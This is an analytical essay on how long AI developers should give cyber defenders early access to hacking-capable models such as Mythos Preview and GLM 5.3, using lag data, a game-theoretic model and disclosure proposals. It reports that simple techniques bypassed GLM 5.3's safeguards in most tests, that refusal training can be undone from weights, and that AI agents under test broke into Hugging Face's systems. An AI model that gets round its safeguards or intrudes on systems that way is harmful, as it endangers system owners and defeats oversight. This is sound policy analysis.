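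In 1974, IBM researchers designing the cipher DES discovered a powerful attack on ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened DES against it and, after discussions with the NSA, kept it secret. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained twenty years later that publication would have weakened the United States' advantage in cryptography. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir found the technique independently and published it in 1990. By then, designers who didn't know about it had created other ciphers that it could break, including Japan's FEAL. The embargo protected DES and helped the NSA read foreign messages, but it left users of those other ciphers exposed.

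The NSA should be told, because it defends the most sensitive US systems and few other bodies can check such a result, but telling it first or letting it decide alone would be dangerous. A company could send the same report on the same day to the NSA, NIST and a group of outside cryptographers, with a review date that no single recipient can postpone. Soghoian wants cryptographers to be briefed and free to speak about what they learn, and NIST rather than the NSA to speak for the government. As Soghoian understands it, the experts who know about the current findings have promised to keep quiet and risk losing access if they talk.

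The panel that reviewed the lattice results could fill the outside role. Its 21 members work in the United States, Europe and Asia, so they would also represent some of the foreign users whom an American agency has less reason to protect. But the group has not explained how it chooses cases or whether it has any formal authority, according to *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026). It can currently review only what a company chooses to show it, and under the proposed rules the NSA would see those findings first.

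## How long a head start lasts and how long it should be

Replacing a weak encryption method can take more than a decade, but holding back a model gains a developer only months. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. By the end of August, anyone could download a model that wrote exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview did.

### How quickly other models caught up

Lbath and colleagues recorded when an AI system first did each part of the work on real software without human help. They then looked for the first publicly available system and the first open-weight system to match it. They rate a system as capable if most of its results are correct, and as expert if it is right as often as a human expert, or about nine times in ten.

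| Task and standard | Months until a public system matched the first | Months until an open-weight system did |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws, capable | 5.0 | 9.9 |
| Proving that flaws are real, capable | 2.3 | 9.9 |
| Writing patches, capable | 0.2 | 9.5 (estimate) |
| Checking patches, capable | 6.4 | 11.8 (estimate) |
| Finding flaws, expert | 8.9 | 13.7 |
| Proving that flaws are real, expert | 8.9 | 13.7 |

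The two estimates come from benchmarks and inference, because nobody had shown open-weight systems doing this work on real software.

These delays overstate how far behind the models themselves were. A date is recorded only after someone has built a search tool around a model, run it on real code, confirmed the results and published them. The open-weight date for expert work is October 2026, when a tool using DeepSeek V4 Pro produced reports that were 94.5% correct. But DeepSeek had released that model about six months earlier, and an attacker could have used it the same way without telling anyone. Some of the dates also depend on a single source. Without the earliest source at either end, the nine-month delay before public systems reached the expert standard becomes anything from about a week to almost ten months.

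Evaluators who give open and closed models the same test don't have to wait for a published result. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as did the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Barry's short analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives an estimate of the lag. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports another, from Lyptus Research.

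| Source | Open-weight models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM 5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI, cited by Lbath and colleagues | GLM 5.3 | About 4 months |
| Lyptus Research | Several | About 5.7 months |
| Barry | GLM 5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Lbath and colleagues | Record-setting models on twelve benchmarks since 2024 | About 8 months |

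Part of the spread comes from the choice of task. On 70 short hacking tasks, AISI found that GLM 5.2 did as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM 5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has fewer such simulations. Averages that go back to 2024 also include a period when open models were further behind. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

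Lyptus measures AI systems' hacking ability by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human expert. By that measure, their ability has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Lyptus estimates that open models lag the best closed models by the same 5.7 months, so they can handle tasks about half as long.

### GLM 5.3

In July AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would match the latest jump in closed ones. On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM 5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Mythos Preview's skill had come from general improvements, so a rival could reach the same ability faster by training for hacking directly.

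Z.ai also released a model to defenders first. It gave selected security partners access in controlled environments and held back the model's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. It then published the weights for anyone to use.

Anthropic compared GLM 5.3 and Mythos Preview on flaws in browser engines. GLM 5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a difference small enough that chance could easily produce it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the models Project Glasswing had given defenders a head start in preparing for "have now arrived". Z.ai released GLM 5.3's weights about 20 weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Some partners had started several weeks before the announcement, so their lead was nearer six months.

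Other closed models had caught up much sooner. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, in the same month as Mythos Preview. But OpenAI still controls who can use GPT-5.5, so the downloadable GLM 5.3 better marks the end of the head start.

Fasano and colleagues got past GLM 5.3's safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of their tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because Claude competes with GLM, but the exact rate hardly matters for a skilled attacker. According to AISI, people who hold a model's weights can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

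Losing the lead also endangers users whose software already has a fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3 built its exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that users could not yet install. Anthropic had earlier reported that Mythos Preview built 8 exploits from 18 Firefox patches and, without source code, 8 more from 21 Windows patches.

*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who observed on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. That was less than six weeks after the weights came out, and investigators can rarely tell which model an attacker ran on a private computer. Still, Lambert's observation suggests that the end of a lead brings a growing risk rather than an immediate wave of attacks.

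Defenders can use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM 5.2 to help defend itself in July, when AI agents OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. A critic quoted in the article replied that attackers adapt faster, since a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

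### A game between a laboratory, a defender and an attacker

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) ask how long a laboratory should let defenders use a new model before everyone else. They model the decision as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a choice first and the others respond. The paper, which comes mainly from the German computer security research centre CISPA, extends Arora, Telang and Xu's model of disclosure deadlines from publishing a flaw to releasing an AI model.

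The game runs for 48 rounds of one week each:

1. The laboratory chooses *W*, the number of weeks for which only the defender has the new model. If *W* is 0, both sides get it at once. The laboratory can also withhold it from both for the whole game, which the paper calls an embargo, though nobody shares a secret in that case.
2. Each week, the defender takes one step on one flaw. It must find the flaw, write a patch, test it and release it.
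3. In the same week, the attacker also takes one step. It must find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then attack every week. Once a patch is out, the attacker can work backwards from the patch instead.
4. Each step except releasing a patch succeeds with a probability that depends on the player's current model. After a release, users install the patch at a steady rate and all of them have it after nine weeks.

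The defender loses one unit for each week of an attack on a flaw that nobody has patched, and loses less as more users install the patch. The attacker gains whatever the defender loses. Because the game has a fixed end, the researchers can solve it backwards from the last week, working out each side's best move in every situation. They repeat this for every possible *W* and pick the value that is best for the laboratory.

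The defender has more steps to complete, so a better model for both sides does not help both equally. If a step succeeds with probability *q* each week, it takes 1/*q* weeks on average. The paper's estimated probabilities for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview give these average times for a single flaw, leaving out the attacker's option of studying the patch:

| Who has the newer model | Attacker's exploit ready | Defender's patch released | First to finish |
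|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| Defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |

Giving both sides Mythos Preview speeds up the defender by three weeks and the attacker by more than four. A better model also doesn't make users install patches faster. The defender's gain therefore depends on how far its model is ahead of the attacker's, not on how good their shared model is. In the full game with two flaws, moving both sides from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to Mythos Preview made attacks about a quarter more frequent and reduced the defender's total loss only slightly, from 13.8 units to 13.2. Keeping the attacker one model behind cut the loss to 9.5.

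Delay also reduces the laboratory's payoff, which is the defender's result minus *cW*, where *W* is the number of weeks the model is withheld and *c* is the penalty per week. With *c* set at 0.05, the best choice for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks, or 168 days. Compared with immediate release to everyone, that saved the defender 3.48 units and made attacks about a fifth less frequent. The penalty for delay was 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 units, which left a net gain of about 2.3. Withholding the model from both sides was worse, because it incurred the penalty without giving the defender a head start.

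The evidence for having some head start is stronger than the evidence for 168 days in particular. Landolt and colleagues solved the game again 150 times for each of four model upgrades, varying the success rates within their range of uncertainty, and a head start was best in 80% to 95% of the runs. But they could not find public data on how much is lost through delay, so they tried a range of values and chose one for which the best head start was neither zero nor the maximum. Assuming a greater loss shortens the best head start and eventually eliminates it. With one flaw instead of two, the best head start was 84 days.

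The success rates for testing and writing patches had the most influence. A laboratory could therefore help defenders by making its model better at those tasks, as well as by giving them the model sooner.

### Where the game departs from 2026

In the game, the attacker can get a better model only from the laboratory. But Z.ai released GLM 5.3's weights after about 20 weeks, so a 24-week window for Mythos Preview would have outlasted the lead by almost a month. After that point, the delay would still have cost Anthropic money and deprived other defenders of the model, with much less benefit. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between laboratories to later work.

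The game also assumes that the public gets everything the defender had. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 after nine weeks but blocked its hacking abilities, so the public got most of the model early while defenders kept part of their lead over attackers. A laboratory that can do this reliably loses less revenue from a long head start, because it can sell the model in the meantime.

In the game, a single defender finds, patches and releases everything. That is more like Microsoft working on Windows than a volunteer who receives unexpected reports from Anthropic and has no access to the model. The game also has at most three flaws, whereas Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones by late May. Going from one flaw to two doubled the best window, which suggests that a long queue of flaws calls for a longer lead. But nobody can extrapolate from two flaws to thousands.

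The defender in the model can also watch the attacker's progress and time its patches to match. Real defenders often learn of an exploit only after an attack, and can lose their lead without knowing it, as Anthropic apparently did when outsiders reportedly got into Mythos Preview on its first day. The researchers argue that perfect information makes the defender look stronger without changing the value of a gap. That is reasonable for the direction of the result, but an undetected leak closes the gap.

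The success rates come from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which played five imaginary experts who read benchmark results and estimated how often each step would succeed in a week. GPT-5.1 was not one of the models being assessed, which avoided an obvious bias. Even so, the estimates substitute for measurements that nobody has made, and the researchers offer the result as support for a strategy, not as a precise duration.

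### How many flaws defenders can fix in time

A simpler calculation deals with the long queues that the game leaves out. Suppose defenders know of *N* flaws, fix *c* of them a month, and have a lead of *L* months. The share still open at the end is 1 − *cL*/*N*, or zero if they finish early. For 1,000 flaws:

| Fixes a month | Still open after 2 months | After 4 months | After 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
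| 25 | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| 100 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 250 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Doubling the number of fixes a month, *c*, helps as much as doubling the lead, *L*. A laboratory cannot stop its rivals from catching up, but it can pay for engineers to review reports and write patches, so it usually has more control over *c* than *L*.

The numbers for open-source software are far worse than those in the middle row. By November, Anthropic had sent about 5,100 reports to maintainers, who were fixing about 100 flaws a month. At that pace, a four-month lead would leave 92% of the flaws open and an eight-month lead 84%. Maintainers would have to fix almost 1,300 a month to finish in four months.

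Maintainers who fix the worst flaws first remove more of the danger than these percentages suggest, and an attacker with a comparable model will not find every flaw on the defenders' list. But the list keeps growing during the lead, and the formula counts a flaw as closed when its patch is released, even though users have yet to install it. Landolt and colleagues use an industry average of 63 days for installing a patch. If users take two months, a four-month lead protects them only from flaws that defenders fixed in the first two. With 1,000 flaws and 100 fixes a month, 80% would still be open on users' machines when the lead ends, not the 60% the formula gives.

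### How many recipients can stay silent

Adding recipients gets more flaws fixed each month but makes a leak more likely. If each recipient has a chance *p* of leaking in a month, the chance that all *k* recipients stay silent for *m* months is (1 − *p*) to the power *km*. This formula extends CERT/CC's calculation over time. The table uses a *p* of 1% and group sizes close to those of Project Glasswing at different stages.

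| Recipients | All silent for 2 months | All silent for 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 79% | 55% |
| 50 | 37% | 8% |
| 200 | 2% | Less than 0.01% |

The 1% is an assumption, since nobody has measured how often such organisations leak. At 0.1% a month, 200 recipients would have a 67% chance of going two months without a leak. Leaks may also not be independent. In the extreme case where every leak comes through one supplier that all the recipients share, with a 1% chance of leaking each month, the chance of two months without a leak is 98% for any number of recipients.

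Under the original assumptions, large groups gain little. If each recipient fixes ten flaws a month, the lead lasts at most five months, and the first leak ends it, then on average 12 recipients would fix about 450 flaws before the lead ends, 50 would fix about 920, and 200 about 1,000. The group of 200 works four times as fast as the group of 50, but its secret leaks about four times as soon.

A leak need not end the head start if the model is hosted, because the developer can cancel a leaked login. It can't recall a leaked list of flaws, so it could give many organisations access to the model but let each see only the flaws in its own software. A leak would then expose one organisation's list and leave the others' head start intact.

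### Proposals for a standing rule

Anthropic and Z.ai each designed their own release. Two proposals would make early access for defenders routine, and the table compares them with Z.ai's release. The first is an online forum post titled *Proposal*, which describes a "Glasswing Standard". The second is *Giving Cyber Defenders First Access to Frontier AI Security Models*, by BSA, a trade association of software companies.

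| | Glasswing Standard | BSA | Z.ai's release of GLM 5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A new model from a major laboratory | A model that enables "substantially more sophisticated" discovery and exploitation than other available models | Z.ai's own judgement of the risk |
| Length | Two to three months | Not stated | Two weeks |
| Who chooses the recipients | The laboratories and the government together | A voluntary process run by companies and governments | Z.ai |
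| Who ends it | The laboratory at first, perhaps a formal approval body later | Not stated | Z.ai |

Under the Glasswing Standard, the same group of organisations would try each new model and regularly publish whether they thought it was safe to release. At first they would only advise, but over time their reports would show whose judgement was reliable. The government could later build a formal approval process, or require the consent of a large majority of the group. The proposal also says bug reports should eventually become rare before release. That could take far longer than two to three months, and the post does not say which condition would take priority.

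A commenter objected that the rule would concentrate power. Whoever vets the recipients will tend to trust established organisations, so those organisations would get stronger tools while everyone else waited. Some of these organisations, such as governments, also break into computers. Skilled attackers would work hard to pass the vetting, while busy ordinary defenders might not bother to apply.

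The proposal's author replied that a few months of access is a small advantage, that laboratories can see how recipients use a hosted model, and that a few dozen organisations are easier to monitor than the whole public. The author added that rotating the membership could spread the benefit. The commenter answered that a few months is a large part of the time between models, and that rotation would only pass the advantage among similar organisations.

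The author's reply works if the public gets the same abilities two or three months later. Project Glasswing has not met that condition, because its members still have a less restricted version than the public does. Neither side mentioned that the group would also have a conflict of interest. A bank or security company that benefits from exclusive access has a reason to keep reporting that the model is not yet safe to give to its competitors.

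BSA's proposal has the better rule for when to delay a release. A new model that is no more dangerous than the ones attackers already have would face no delay, which fits the finding that a head start helps defenders only when it gives them more capable models than attackers have. BSA wants one predictable process, coordinated across countries, with defined roles and criteria, that gives the tools first to the defenders who would have the most impact. Many of those defenders would be large software companies, the kind of company BSA represents. Like the 2024 plan for a US clearing house, the proposal does not say when the head start should end.

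Z.ai raised the main objection to such a system when it launched GLM 5.3. According to Baptista and Chen, the company argued that advanced defensive tools should be in the hands of open-source developers and small security teams, not controlled by a few closed-model companies. The best reply is that a head start for large vendors also protects the many people who use their software, and that small teams can get access later, before the general public. That reply is weak for a small project whose code nobody in the first group will check. A rule could reserve places in that group for such projects, or require recipients to look for flaws in the open-source code they depend on and help fix them.

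A voluntary rule also depends on developers that may not want to join. According to The Next Web, a voluntary White House framework provides for reviews of some closed models for hacking risk but reportedly does not yet cover open ones. Z.ai's two-week delay suggests that an open-weight developer will accept some waiting, but it was too short to achieve much. With 1,000 flaws and 100 fixes a month, 95% of the flaws would remain unfixed after two weeks.

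Because BSA's trigger compares a model with others already available, one open-weight release can remove the reason for holding back any closed model of similar ability. A rule could make this explicit by setting a maximum length in advance and ending the head start early if an independent evaluator finds a comparable model that anyone can download. Two to three months would have been shorter than Mythos Preview's lead, unlike the 24 weeks from *The Oracle's Gambit*. If the lag keeps shrinking as it did between 2025 and 2026, the maximum will have to shrink too.
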